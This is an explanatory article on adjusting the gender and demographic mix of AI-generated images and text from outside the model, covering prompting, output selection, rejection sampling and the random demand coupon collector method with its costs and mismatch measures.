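# Steering the demographic mix of AI-generated images and text without access to the model

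## What it means to steer a demographic mix from outside the model

Generative models turn a written request, called a prompt, into an image or a passage of text. A prompt such as "a doctor" leaves gender, race and age open, but the picture must show a particular person, and a pattern appears over many requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) counted men and women in sets of 100 portraits from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Men made up 98 of the surgeons, 99 of the cardiologists, 79 of the paramedics and none of the nurses. A broader study, *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), covered 965 images and found men in 61% of them overall, in 93% of those for stereotypically male jobs and in 22.5% of those for stereotypically female ones. Generated text is skewed too. AI models nearly erase female characters from children's stories about animals,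 according to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026).

These patterns come largely from the training data, but they can be stronger in the output than in the data. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), cites a case where the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, compared with 25% in the training set.

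Someone who wants a different demographic mix could retrain the model, but most users lack both access to the model and the computing power to retrain it. They can only change their inputs or choose among the outputs.

### One request for a doctor

Suppose a model given the prompt "a doctor" shows a man 80% of the time and a woman 20%, and a user wants an even split. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the real figures for paramedics above and less skewed than those for surgeons. Gender, like race and age, is a demographic category known as a protected attribute. A generated doctor has no identity, so the category can only refer to how the person looks.

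The 80% and 20% are the model's source rates for this prompt. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, write pᵢ for the probability that an output falls into category i, so here p = (0.8, 0.2). The user normally doesn't know these rates and can only estimate them by generating many doctors and counting how many fall into each category. The estimate holds only for that prompt. In *Beyond the Prompt*, adding "beautiful" to the prompt changed the number of men per 100 from 79 to 21 for paramedics and from 98 to 75 for surgeons, while the number for nurses stayed at zero.

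The target distribution, q, is the mix the user wants, here (0.5, 0.5). Equal shares and shares that match workforce or census statistics are common choices, but the mathematics works for any proportions. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) aimed for 75% young and 25% old people while also balancing gender and race. People disagree about which target is right. The user also has to decide what "half and half" means for a batch. It can mean exactly five women in every ten pictures, or a fair coin toss for each picture, which will often give six and four. Jiang and colleagues mostly use the coin toss.

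An annotator must also decide whether each picture shows a man or a woman. The annotator may be a trained classifier, a person, or a vision-language model (one that takes in both pictures and text). Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI. Nizam and Davis (2026) studied skin tone in *Who Defines Fairness?*, cropping each face and computing the tone from its colours. Every demographic share is calculated from the annotator's labels, so labelling mistakes directly affect the result. Some pictures fit no category, perhaps because the doctor is facing away. Jiang and colleagues label these "other" and give that category a target share of zero.

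The user in the example has black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and receive outputs but can't see or control the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its internal activations (the numbers it computes along the way) or the sampling process that produces the output. Commercial image services offer similar access. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* lists request fields for the model version, the quality, the amount of planning before rendering and the size, and leaves the description of the picture to the prompt. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide adds fields for file format and compression. None of these settings controls who appears in the picture.

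Each call to such a service takes time and usually money. Jiang and colleagues therefore measure a method by its query cost, the expected number of model calls. Random numbers generated on the user's own computer do not count toward this total.

### Changing the prompt, or choosing among the outputs

Suppose the user needs ten pictures.

One way to steer the mix is to toss a coin before each request and ask for "a female doctor" on heads and "a male doctor" on tails. In this method, attribute-specific prompting, the user draws the attribute at random from the target distribution, outside the model, and names it in the prompt. Each picture takes one request. Nizam and Davis use a similar method, but instead of drawing at random, they split a fixed number of images across the prompt variants in proportion to the target. For ten pictures and an even target, that means five requests of each kind.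 They then label the pictures to check how close the mix came to the target.

When a user flips a fair coin to choose between two prompts, the resulting mix depends on how reliably the model follows each one. This reliability is usually measured by the compliance rate, the fraction of outputs whose label matches the attribute in the prompt. Suppose "a male doctor" always gives a man but "a female doctor" gives a woman only nine times in ten. The overall compliance rate is then 95%, but women make up only 45% of the pictures. If both prompts failed equally often, the mix would still be 50/50. To predict the mix, the user therefore needs to know the compliance rate for each prompt.

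A simpler method is to put the random choice in the prompt with a sampling instruction, such as "Pick a man or a woman with equal probability, then show that person as a doctor." The user writes one prompt and sends it ten times. Any randomising then happens inside the model, and the user can check it only by counting the results.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *ITI-GEN* that some attributes are hard to describe in a prompt. Their main example is fine gradations of skin tone.

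The other method, selection, acts on the outputs. The user sends "a doctor" unchanged repeatedly, has the annotator label each picture, and returns a chosen subset. Suppose the coin tosses call for five men and five women. Getting the men takes six or seven calls on average, but getting the women takes about 25, because only one picture in five shows a woman. Returning ten pictures therefore takes about 25 calls, or 2.5 per picture, and the user discards about fifteen surplus pictures of men.

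The number of calls needed depends heavily on the rarest category the user wants. At the 2% rate for women among generated surgeons, getting five women would take about 250 calls. If the true rate is zero, no number of calls is enough, because selection can only return what the model already produces.

The advantage of selection is that it doesn't alter the images. It returns women doctors that the model generated from the prompt "a doctor", with the clothes, ages and settings they already had. Prompting for "a female doctor" may change these details. Selection also doesn't require putting the attribute into words, only an annotator that can recognise it, so it avoids the problem Zhang and colleagues describe.

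A user can combine prompting and selection by naming the attribute in the prompt and then choosing among the results. The prompt then achieves most of the balance, and selection corrects the model's errors. Jiang and colleagues present selection as a complement to prompting for this reason.

### How far 80/20 is from 50/50

Papers in this area report the remaining mismatch in different units, and the same improvement can look modest in one and dramatic in another.

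Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

½ × (|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.30.

It has a direct reading. Thirty pictures in every hundred would have to switch category for the mix to match the target.

KL divergence weighs each category by the logarithm of the ratio between its actual and its wanted share. With the actual shares first, as Jiang and colleagues have it, the sum is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which here comes to

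0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats,

the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This number measures how quickly the pictures give themselves away. Each one adds on average 0.19 nats of evidence that the source is the 80/20 model rather than a fair one, so after ten pictures the typical odds are about 7 to 1. The order matters: with the target first, the same two distributions give 0.22. KL divergence is also unforgiving about categories that should not occur. If one picture in a thousand lands in "other", where the target is zero, the divergence is infinite, while the total variation distance hardly moves.

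The simplest measure adds up the squared differences, which gives 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 for the doctors. Nizam and Davis call this Alignment Error. In *Balancing Act*, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) take the square root of the summed squared differences from equal shares and call it Fairness Discrepancy. That gives 0.42 for the doctors, so the two papers' numbers are not directly comparable.

| Men/women in the outputs | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) | Sum of squared differences |
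|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 80/20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 98/2 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 100/0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

A method that moves the doctors from 80/20 to 60/40 cuts the total variation distance by two thirds and the other two measures by roughly nine tenths, because those two grow with the square of the gap near an even split. Both figures are correct, but after "a 90% reduction" there are still three men for every two women.

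None of the measures comes with a threshold for success. Smith and colleagues complain that much of the literature names an ideal and reports the distance to it without stating how close is close enough. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) is more specific than most, setting a band of four percentage points either side of 50%.

### Methods that need more than prompts and outputs

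Many of the best-known methods need more access than the user in the example has. Most apply to diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Shen and colleagues fine-tune the model's weights, or at least train a few artificial tokens placed before the prompt. Friedrich and colleagues leave the weights alone but intervene in the sampling process, pushing the picture toward one gender as the noise is removed. Parihar and colleagues steer a whole batch through the network's internal features, and *Debias Anything* (2026) also uses internal activations to guide generation. ITI-GEN learns prompt tokens from reference photographs; these are vectors rather than words, so the model must accept raw embeddings as input. Gerych, Hickey and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Pretrained Generative Models by Uniformly Sampling Semantic Attributes*, control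 the starting noise, as does *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), which searches for noise that makes "photo of a doctor" produce a chosen demographic. Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, add steering vectors to the activations where the model combines the words of the prompt with the image. A company could run any of these methods behind its own service, but its customers don't have the access they require.

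### Who wants this, and why from outside

One use of steering is to control representation, the mix of people that viewers see. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images shifted people's beliefs about the actual distribution of groups. A publisher illustrating a careers leaflet might care about little besides representation.

The other use is synthetic data, where generated examples stand in for a real population and their proportions feed into a calculation. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a dataset for auditing a face-recognition system, which should reflect the people the audit is about. They also generate text descriptions of fictional patients, of the kind that could be used to test digital health assistants. In these uses, the wrong mix gives the wrong result. If a system fails on 2% of men and 10% of women, it fails 6% of the time on a population split 50/50.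 On the doctors, who are 80% men and 20% women, it would seem to fail only 3.6% of the time. The gap of 2.4 points is the total variation distance, 0.30, times the 8-point difference between the groups' failure rates.

For either purpose, methods that reach inside the model would often be the natural choice, but they aren't available for many of the strongest models. Jiang and colleagues note that the public mostly gets access to frontier models through web interfaces and APIs (the channels by which programs send requests) rather than as weights to download, and that running models of that size takes substantial computing resources anyway. Smith and colleagues regard prompt changes as a superficial patch that shifts the burden of fairness onto the user and leaves the model's associations as they were. That description is fair, but the objection is weaker for someone who has only a text box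 and would otherwise have to accept the 80/20 mix. An outside method can also still be used when the provider replaces the model, because it doesn't depend on the model's internals, though the source rates may well change, and with them the number of calls needed.

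## Matching a target exactly by choosing among outputs

The number of calls that selection takes depends on the source rates, which a user with black-box access doesn't know. We start with a user who does know them, perhaps because someone has counted thousands of doctors generated by the same model from the same prompt. We also assume that the annotator never makes mistakes, which isn't true of real annotators but makes the mathematics easier to follow.

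### When the source rates are known

In the 80/20 doctors example, men appear four times as often as women. To get an even split, the user can keep every picture of a woman and keep each picture of a man with probability ¼, using a random number generated on their own computer. Out of 100 pictures, this keeps all 20 women and about 20 of the 80 men, or about 40 in total, so each picture kept takes about 2.5 calls.

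Statisticians call this rejection sampling. The mathematician John von Neumann, in *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (1951), described it as a way for computers to turn evenly spread random numbers into numbers with some other distribution: draw a candidate, then accept it with a probability proportional to how common such a number should be. Jiang and colleagues write the rule for attributes. The user accepts a picture of category i with probability

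c · qᵢ/pᵢ.

The ratio qᵢ/pᵢ measures how much the model undersupplies category i. For the doctors, it is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for men and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for women. The constant c scales the ratios down so that no probability exceeds one. Its largest possible value is 1/max(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is 0.4 here. Multiplying each ratio by 0.4 gives the probabilities of ¼ for men and 1 for women.

A single call produces an accepted picture of category i with probability pᵢ × c·qᵢ/pᵢ = c·qᵢ. The source rate cancels, so accepted pictures fall into the categories in exactly the proportions q. The target shares add up to one, so the chance that a call yields any accepted picture at all is c. An event with probability c takes 1/c attempts on average, and the query cost of m pictures is therefore

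m/c = m · max(qᵢ/pᵢ).

No exact method can get below this figure, however much the user knows about the model. To return batches of 100 pictures that average 50 women, the user must generate at least 50 pictures of women per batch on average. If one picture in five shows a woman, that takes an average of 250 calls. The same reasoning applies to every category, and the one most undersupplied relative to its target determines how many calls are needed.

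### Guessing the source rates

The acceptance probabilities depend on pᵢ, so a wrong estimate of the model's split makes the final mix wrong too. A user who wants equal numbers of men and women, and believes the model produces a 70/30 split when it is really 80/20, would keep each man with probability 3/7 and finish with 63% men.

If the source rates are unknown, they can be estimated from a pilot run before rejection sampling begins. Jiang and colleagues simulated this with eight categories, the rarest of which had a source rate of 3%. With the true rates known, rejection sampling would take 4.67 calls per output. Their strictest pilot continued until the margin of error on every rate was at most 30% of the estimate. For a batch of 100, this reduced the KL divergence nearly to zero but took 242 calls per output. Nearly all of those calls were for the pilot, which generated roughly 23,700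 outputs that the procedure then discarded. A batch of 1,000 needed the same pilot and took 28 calls per output. With the loosest pilot, a batch of 100 took only 4.88 calls per output, but the remaining divergence was 0.057 nats per output, nearly a third of what it would have been without selection.

Some of this expense is specific to the design, and a user could try to reduce it by reusing the pilot outputs. The more serious problem is that an estimate from a finite number of images is never exact, so the resulting mix isn't exact either.

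### Exactness without the rates

In the same paper, von Neumann gave an example of hitting a target exactly with a source whose probabilities are unknown. To get a fair result from a biased coin, you toss it twice. If the tosses agree, you discard them and try again; if they differ, you take the first toss as the result. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both have probability p(1 − p), where p is the coin's probability of heads, so the result is fair whatever the bias.

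The same trick works for the pictures of doctors. The user generates pictures in pairs until a pair has one man and one woman, then returns whichever came first. This gives an exact 50/50 mix, and the user doesn't need to know the source rates. But it takes many calls. A pair is mixed with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so each returned picture takes 2/0.32 = 6.25 calls on average.

Probabilists study a more general version of the problem. A Bernoulli factory uses tosses of a coin with unknown bias to simulate a coin whose bias is a chosen function of the unknown one, and a dice enterprise does the same for dice. *From the Bernoulli Factory to a Dice Enterprise via Perfect Sampling* (2019) builds such procedures for functions that are ratios of polynomials. Some functions cannot be simulated. For example, according to *Dice enterprises and polynomial approximation* (2026), no procedure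 turns a coin of unknown bias p into one of bias (p − ½)². A constant target such as ½ is trivial in that setting, because anyone can ignore the unknown coin and toss a fair one. Selecting among a model's outputs is harder, because the user has to provide a picture of a woman and only the model can make one.

The fair coin is still useful, but a computer can toss one without calling the model. Von Neumann's pairs take their randomness from the model's outputs, so each toss requires a model call.

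### The random demand coupon collector

Jiang and colleagues build their exact method on this. In the classic coupon collector's problem, someone buys packets with a random coupon in each until they own a full set. In the random demand coupon collector (RDC), chance also decides what counts as a full set. For ten doctors it works like this:

1. The user draws the ten wanted attributes from the target before sending any prompt. With an even target, that means ten coin tosses, which might come out as woman, man, man, woman, man, woman, woman, man, man, man.
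2. The user sends "a doctor" over and over, labels each picture, and stops as soon as there are at least four women and six men, the numbers on the list.
3. From the women, the user picks four at random, and from the men six. The pictures go out in the order of the list.

With an 80/20 model, this run will usually end when the fourth woman appears, around the twentieth call. The user discards the surplus men and any pictures labelled "other".

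The result is exact because the user draws the list by coin toss before the model produces anything, and the run ends only when the pictures can fill that list. The source rates affect only how long this takes. If every wanted category has some chance of appearing, however small, there will eventually be enough pictures of each, so the run ends with probability one. The source rates can even change during the run. If the provider replaced the model halfway through, the mix would still be right as long as the new model kept producing every category, but the formulas for the length of the run would no longer hold.

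RDC matches the joint distribution, meaning the probability of each possible batch. This is a stronger property than matching the average share. With ten fair coin tosses, about a third of batches have seven or more pictures of one gender, and RDC reproduces this. A user who always returned five women and five men would also average 50%, but two pictures from the same batch would share a gender 44% of the time, against 50% for independent tosses. Such differences matter in calculations that compare pictures with each other. If the user prefers five and five, RDC can match that too, using a random ordering of five women and five men as its list, and the same proof applies.

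Even a small change to the method can bias the result. Suppose a user wants a picture of one doctor and tosses a coin to choose the gender, but tosses again if five calls don't produce a match. A search for a man succeeds within five calls 99.97% of the time, and a search for a woman only 67% of the time. The user therefore abandons far more of the searches for women, and women make up 40% of the doctors returned even though the coin is fair.

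### What it costs

For a single picture, the expected number of calls is easy to work out. If the toss picks category i, the wait for such a picture averages 1/pᵢ calls. Averaging over the toss gives

Σ qᵢ/pᵢ = 0.5/0.8 + 0.5/0.2 = 0.625 + 2.5 = 3.125.

This takes half as many calls as von Neumann's pairs and a quarter more than the 2.5 calls needed by a user who knows the rates. Jiang and colleagues prove that no method can do better for one picture if it has to be exact at every possible source rate.

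The proof depends on the runs that return a woman. In rejection sampling, these runs take 2.5 calls on average and contain one woman and 1.5 rejected men, so 40% of their pictures show women, twice the model's own rate. If the model's rate of women rose slightly, runs with more than their share of women would become more common. When those are the runs that return a woman, the share of women returned would also rise, above the target of one half. So if a method is exact at every source rate, the runs that return a woman must contain women at the model's ordinary rate of 20%. Each of these runs contains at least one woman, so they must average at least five calls. The same reasoning gives at least 1.25 calls for runs that return a man. Half the runs return a woman and half return a man, so the overall average is at least 3.125 calls.

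With larger batches, the penalty for not knowing the rates shrinks quickly. These are the expected numbers of calls for the 80/20 model and an even target:

| Pictures returned | Calls with known rates | Calls with RDC | RDC calls per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.13 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.8 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 25 | 25.4 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 250 | 250.0 | 2.50 |

A user who wants a single doctor and whose coin toss selects "woman" discards every man generated before the first woman appears. In a batch, the user can keep those men for the places assigned to men. By the time the model has generated fifty women, it has normally generated about two hundred men, so filling the men's places requires no extra outputs.

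Jiang and colleagues give a guarantee for the general case, where several categories may be scarce at once. If Lᵢ is the number of pictures of category i on the list, the expected cost of RDC is at most

E[max(Lᵢ/pᵢ)] + √(Σ m·qᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ²).

The first term is the number of calls needed to fill the slowest category if pictures arrived at a steady rate. The second allows for random variation in what the model returns. For 100 doctors the terms are 250 and 31.9, so by the theorem the number of calls is between 250 and about 282. The true figure is at the bottom of that range because only one category is scarce.

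The allowance for luck grows with the square root of the batch size, since lucky and unlucky stretches partly cancel, while the main term grows in proportion to the batch. The number of extra calls per picture therefore tends to zero. For 10,000 doctors, the allowance is 319 calls on top of 25,000, or 1.3%. Jiang and colleagues call RDC first-order optimal because, as batches grow, the ratio of the calls it needs to the fewest possible without known rates tends to one.

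At moderate batch sizes, some other method may be slightly more efficient than RDC. Finding the most efficient one means solving an optimisation problem with infinitely many variables, one for each combination of pictures seen and pictures returned, under constraints that must hold at every possible source rate. Jiang and colleagues describe the problem and explain why standard techniques don't solve it. RDC is already close to the optimum, so the practical loss from using it is probably small.

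RDC compares worst with the alternatives when the model already produces the target mix. If the target is an even split and the model already produces one, a user who returns the first 100 pictures gets an exact result with 100 calls. RDC takes about 111, because the number of pictures that arrive for each group rarely matches the number on the list, and the user has to keep generating until the missing ones arrive. However, a user who doesn't know the source rates can't tell that returning the first 100 would have been safe.

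All these figures are averages. For 100 doctors from the 80/20 model, the standard deviation is about 40 calls, partly because the list may contain more or fewer than fifty women and partly because the model may take many calls to produce them. Rejection sampling with known rates has the same average and a standard deviation of about 19 calls.

### Rare categories

To return m pictures with a share qᵢ in each category i, every exact method needs at least m·qᵢ/pᵢ calls on average, where pᵢ is the category's share in the model's own output. Halving the source rate of the scarcest category therefore doubles the number of calls. Combining attributes increases it further, because combinations are rarer. Suppose 20% of a model's doctors are women, 20% look old and 10% belong to some racial category, all independently. Old women of that category then make up 0.4% of the pictures. If the target gives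 sixteen combinations equal shares of 6.25%, the user needs 6.25/0.4, or about 16, calls for every picture returned.

Real models can be far worse. In one test by Jiang and colleagues, the image model Qwen-Image-2512 produced one of eight wanted group compositions only once in 1,000 photographs, even though the prompts named the compositions. One occurrence is weak evidence of the true rate, but if that rate is 1 in 1,000, an even split over the eight compositions requires 125 calls per returned photograph.

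### Fixed budgets

A user might prefer to limit the number of calls, for example to ten per picture. Jiang and colleagues prove that with such a limit, a user who doesn't know the source rates can't match the target exactly for almost all values of those rates.

Part of the reason is that when women make up 2% of generated surgeons, ten calls have only an 18% chance of producing even one woman, so no method limited to ten calls can return a woman more often than that. With a larger budget, the same problem occurs at lower rates. *Dice enterprises and polynomial approximation* looks for procedures whose chance of a long run falls at a guaranteed speed for every possible weighting of the die. Exact selection with an even target can't have such a guarantee, because for any budget, some source rates are so low that nearly half of all runs, or more, exceed it.

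A method with a capped number of calls can't be exact at every source rate, even if we exclude rates at which women are very rare. With at most n calls, the probability of returning a woman is a polynomial in the source rate p, of degree n or lower. It is zero when p is zero, because there are then no women to return, so it can't be one half everywhere. It can therefore equal one half at no more than n of the infinitely many values of p between zero and one.

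A user might toss a coin to choose a gender, generate up to ten pictures until one matches, and keep the last picture if none does. With the 80/20 model, this gives 44.6% women. The method gives exactly half women only if the model already does, in which case selection is unnecessary. A user who knew that the model produces 20% women could correct the result with a coin that lands on "woman" 56% of the time, but that correction would be wrong for a model with a different rate. A user who has a fixed limit on calls and doesn't know the model's rate must accept some error, but variants of RDC can keep it small.

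### Categories the model never produces

If the source never produces a category that the target includes, no selection method can match the target exactly, and an RDC run with that category on its list never ends.

Users can't distinguish a rate of zero from a very low one. *Beyond the Prompt* reports 100 nurses without a single man, but a model that produces men 3% of the time would give such a sample about one time in twenty. At that rate, an even split of men and women would take around 17 calls per picture, which would be practical for many users, but at a rate of zero the run would never finish.

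The user can then drop the category from the target or change the prompt. A prompt that names the missing attribute changes the source rates, and RDC works the same way with the new rates. It also works on a mixture of several prompts, because the proof of exactness doesn't depend on where the pictures come from.

### What stays the same within each category

RDC changes how many women doctors it returns, but not what they look like. Only the labels and the user's own random numbers determine when to stop and which pictures to keep, so each returned woman is a random draw from the women doctors that the model makes for this prompt. A user who picked the sharpest or most attractive pictures would still get the gender mix exactly right, but the women would no longer be random draws.

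Jiang and colleagues treat preserving variety within each category as one goal of selection, and it matters most for synthetic data. If the women doctors in the model's pictures resemble women doctors in the real population, and likewise for the men, then the selected set is statistically the same as a sample from a population with the target mix. Any average error rate measured on it will be right, apart from sampling noise. Only a comparison of the pictures with real data can show whether the resemblance holds.

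For representation, the same property has a drawback as well as a benefit, because it leaves stereotypes within each category unchanged. If the model tends to give women doctors a warm smile and men doctors a stern look, a perfectly balanced set will contain the same contrast, which may be easier to notice with more women in the set.

Selecting on one attribute also shifts any others that are linked to it. Suppose that 20% of the doctors a model generates are women, and that 70% of the women look young, compared with 20% of the men. Young-looking doctors then make up 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30% of the total. If the user selects equal numbers of women and men, that share rises to 45%. Jiang and colleagues observed a shift of this kind in their generated patient descriptions.

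The user can also control age by treating each combination of gender and age as its own category. In this example, the source rates are 64% old men, 16% young men, 14% young women and 6% old women. With a target of 25% for each, half of the women and half of the men will look young. The number of calls per picture rises from 2.5 to about 4.2 in large batches, because old women are now the scarcest category. Features outside these categories, such as clothing or setting, can remain as closely tied to gender and age as the model made them.

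## Approximate matches, query limits and running quotas

An exact even split of 100 doctors from the 80/20 model takes about 250 calls on average, and sometimes many more. A user who accepts a small mismatch needs fewer calls and can also set a firm limit on them. Jiang and colleagues allow for this by extending RDC, in which the user tosses coins to draw a list of wanted attributes, then calls the model until the pictures can fill the list.

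### How close the pictures in hand can come

Suppose a user wants pictures of ten doctors with an even target, and twenty calls have produced sixteen men and four women. If a coin toss decides each doctor's gender, the batch will need four women or fewer 38% of the time. The existing pictures can fill any of those batches, but not a batch with five or more women. The 38% is the feasible mass, the probability that the outputs collected so far are enough to assemble a batch drawn from the target.

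The feasible mass, α, is the total probability that the target gives to the lists the pictures can fill, and it limits how close the match can be. The user has to return one of these lists. The closest match keeps them in their target proportions, so each comes up 1/α times as often as under the target. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, −ln α, and any other way of choosing among the same lists has a larger divergence. Here the minimum divergence is −ln 0.377 = 0.98 nats for the batch, or about 0.1 per picture.

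To get this match, the user keeps redrawing the ten coin tosses until the list has no more than four women. Redrawing takes no model calls, but it biases the result, and women make up only 34% of such batches. Still, no other choice from the same pictures has a smaller KL divergence, and the user can calculate the mismatch from the counts without knowing the source rates.

For ten doctors from the 80/20 model, the match improves as women arrive:

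| Women in hand | Typical number of calls | Feasible mass | Smallest mismatch (nats per batch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 17% | 1.76 |
| 4 | 20 | 38% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 25 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 6 | 30 | 83% | 0.19 |
| 8 | 40 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 50 | 100% | 0 |

By this standard an exact match needs ten women, which takes about fifty calls, while RDC takes about 25. RDC needs fewer calls because it fills a single list drawn beforehand, and it is exact only across many runs. The feasible mass describes one run, given the pictures that run produced.

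### Stopping at a chosen mismatch or a chosen number of calls

Jiang and colleagues' anytime RDC has a batch ready after every call, once there are enough pictures to make one. It gives every possible list a random time, drawn from an exponential distribution whose rate is proportional to the list's target probability. Likelier lists therefore tend to get earlier times, and within any group of lists, each list's chance of having the earliest time is proportional to its target probability. The current batch is always the list with the earliest time among those that the pictures generated so far can fill.

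New pictures make more lists fillable, and a newly fillable list replaces the current choice only if its clock rings earlier. Once the list with the earliest clock of all becomes fillable, no other list can replace it, and the run ends with an exact draw from the target. A hundred coin tosses have about 10³⁰ possible outcomes, too many to set a clock for each. Instead, after each call the algorithm draws a single clock for all the newly fillable lists together, with a rate equal to their combined probability, and picks one of those lists.

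A user who will stop only once can get the same distribution more simply, by drawing a list at the start and redrawing at the end if the pictures can't fill it. The clocks are useful when the run might end at any time, for example because the service goes down. The decision to stop may depend on how many pictures of each category have arrived, but not on which batch is in the lead, because waiting for a batch the user likes will bias the result.

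The first of two stopping rules, thresholded anytime RDC, lets the user choose a tolerance ε for the whole batch. The run stops when −ln α falls to ε or when the original list can be filled. With ten doctors and a tolerance of half a nat, the run normally ends by the time the fifth woman appears. Jiang and colleagues prove that the mismatch stays within ε at any source rates, as long as every category has some chance of appearing. The number of calls has no limit. If the model showed women only 2% of the time, getting five would take about 250 calls.

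The second rule, capped anytime RDC, limits each run to a chosen number of calls. No method with the same cap achieves a smaller average single-run mismatch, but that average can still be large. If the model produces women 2% of the time, two runs in three would reach a cap of twenty calls without producing a woman, and the user would have to return ten men.

A cap on calls can even leave the user with no valid batch. If a fifth of the pictures show no recognisable person and the user needs ten usable pictures from at most ten calls, 89% of runs produce too few. Raising the cap to twenty calls reduces the failure rate to below one in a thousand.

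### What a tolerated mismatch saves

For large batches, a simple formula gives the lowest possible cost. A user who tolerates δ nats per output can aim for any mix r that lies within δ of the target q, and the cheapest such mix costs

min max(rᵢ/pᵢ), over all r with KL(r‖q) ≤ δ,

calls per output. With an 80/20 model and a 50/50 target, a mix of 60% men and 40% women lies 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.02 nats from the target. Its cost is the larger of 0.6/0.8 and 0.4/0.2, which is 2.0 calls, compared with 2.5 for the exact split.

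| Mix aimed for (men/women) | Mismatch (nats per output) | Calls per output |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 55/45 | 0.005 | 2.25 |
| 60/40 | 0.020 | 2.00 |
| 70/30 | 0.082 | 1.50 |
| 80/20 | 0.193 | 1.00 |

Saving the first half call adds only 0.02 nats per picture, compared with 0.11 for the last half call, but even the smaller amount adds up over a batch. At 0.02 nats per picture, 100 pictures provide two nats of evidence that the mix is not even, or typical odds of about 7 to 1.

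Jiang and colleagues prove that the threshold rule reaches this frontier as batches grow. At moderate batch sizes, it needs somewhat more calls. With a tolerance of 0.02 nats per picture, generating 100 pictures of doctors takes about 219 calls, and generating 1,000 takes about 2,040. The theorem guarantees only that, for m pictures, the rule uses at most 3√m/min(pᵢ) more calls than the best possible, which for 100 doctors is a loose bound of 150 extra calls.

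Their simulation has eight categories, with source rates from 3% to 20% and target shares from 9% to 15%. In batches of 100, 500 and 1,000, both stopping rules brought the mismatch below 0.05 nats per output with 1.85 to 2.18 calls per output. An exact match with known rates took 4.67 calls. Returning the outputs unselected leaves a mismatch of 0.19 nats, so the stopping rules removed roughly three quarters of it.

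Most of the remaining quarter falls on one category. At two calls per output, the most efficient mix in the formula gives the rarest category 6% of the places instead of its target of 14%. The second rarest gets 10% instead of 12%, and the other six all get slightly more than their targets. Someone who wants the mix to represent a rare group may find this a poor result, even though the overall number looks good. For comparison, 0.05 nats from an even two-category target corresponds to a split of about 66/34.

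The results were similar in six other simulated settings, with three to sixteen categories. With batches of only five outputs, the number of calls differed noticeably from the formula's prediction. Even when the model already produces the target mix, the threshold rule at moderate tolerances takes extra calls, as exact RDC does.

### Estimating the rates first

Estimating the source rates in a pilot run and then using rejection sampling does worse than anytime RDC. Jiang and colleagues' results for the same eight categories show this at three batch sizes:

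| Batch size | Calls per output, loosest pilot | Mismatch, loosest pilot (nats per output) | Calls per output, strictest pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.88 | 0.057 | 242 |
| 500 | 4.32 | 0.077 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 4.24 | 0.081 | 28 |

The loosest pilot took about twice as many calls as anytime RDC and still left a larger mismatch.

Rejection sampling with estimated rates discards its pilot outputs. It also aims for the full target, so it rejects about as many outputs as an exact method would. Its mismatch with the target comes from wrong estimates and saves hardly any calls. In anytime RDC, the mismatch comes from stopping before enough of the rare category has arrived, which saves calls because most of them go to waiting for that category.

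A wrong estimate also pushes every output in the batch in the same direction, so the error becomes easier to detect in larger batches. With the strictest pilot, the total variation distance between whole batches and the target rose from 0.007 for 100 outputs to 0.056 for 1,000.

### Every batch, or batches on average

The best way to spend a limited number of calls depends on how the user measures mismatch. With KL divergence, it is best to keep every large batch near the same compromise. With total variation distance, Jiang and colleagues show that the best method for large batches is to gamble. Before the first call, the user tosses a weighted coin. With probability 1 − ε they run exact RDC, and otherwise they return the first outputs that the model produces. The total variation distance is then at most ε, and the cost per output is

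1 + (1 − ε)(κ − 1),

where κ is the cost of an exact match, 2.5 for the doctors.

With ε = ⅓, this comes to 2.0 calls per picture, the same as the 60/40 compromise. The average share of women is also the same (⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 20% = 40%). Nearly every large batch has about 40% women under the compromise, whereas under the gamble two thirds of the batches are draws from the even target and one third have the 80/20 mix that the user was trying to avoid. The gamble is worse by KL divergence, at about 0.06 nats per picture against 0.02 for the compromise. It is better by total variation distance when batches are large, because two thirds of its batches are still draws from the even target, while a large 60/40 batch is clearly distinguishable from such a draw.

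A publisher who prints only one set of pictures would have a one-in-three chance of printing the unbalanced set, however good the average is. Someone who pools hundreds of batches might not mind. Jiang and colleagues point out that the gamble doesn't control the mismatch or the number of calls in an individual run.

They also describe a milder version of the same trade, in which the threshold rule lowers the required feasible mass by a random factor in each run. The guarantee still holds across runs and the expected number of calls never rises, but some runs stop with pictures that would not have met the original threshold.

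Judging each run separately can also be too strict. If a perfectly balanced model produces one picture and it shows a man, that picture can fill only half of the possible one-item lists, so the mismatch is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Over many runs, the same model has no mismatch. The mismatch averaged over single runs is never smaller than the mismatch across runs, so the threshold rule can safely use that average as an upper limit.

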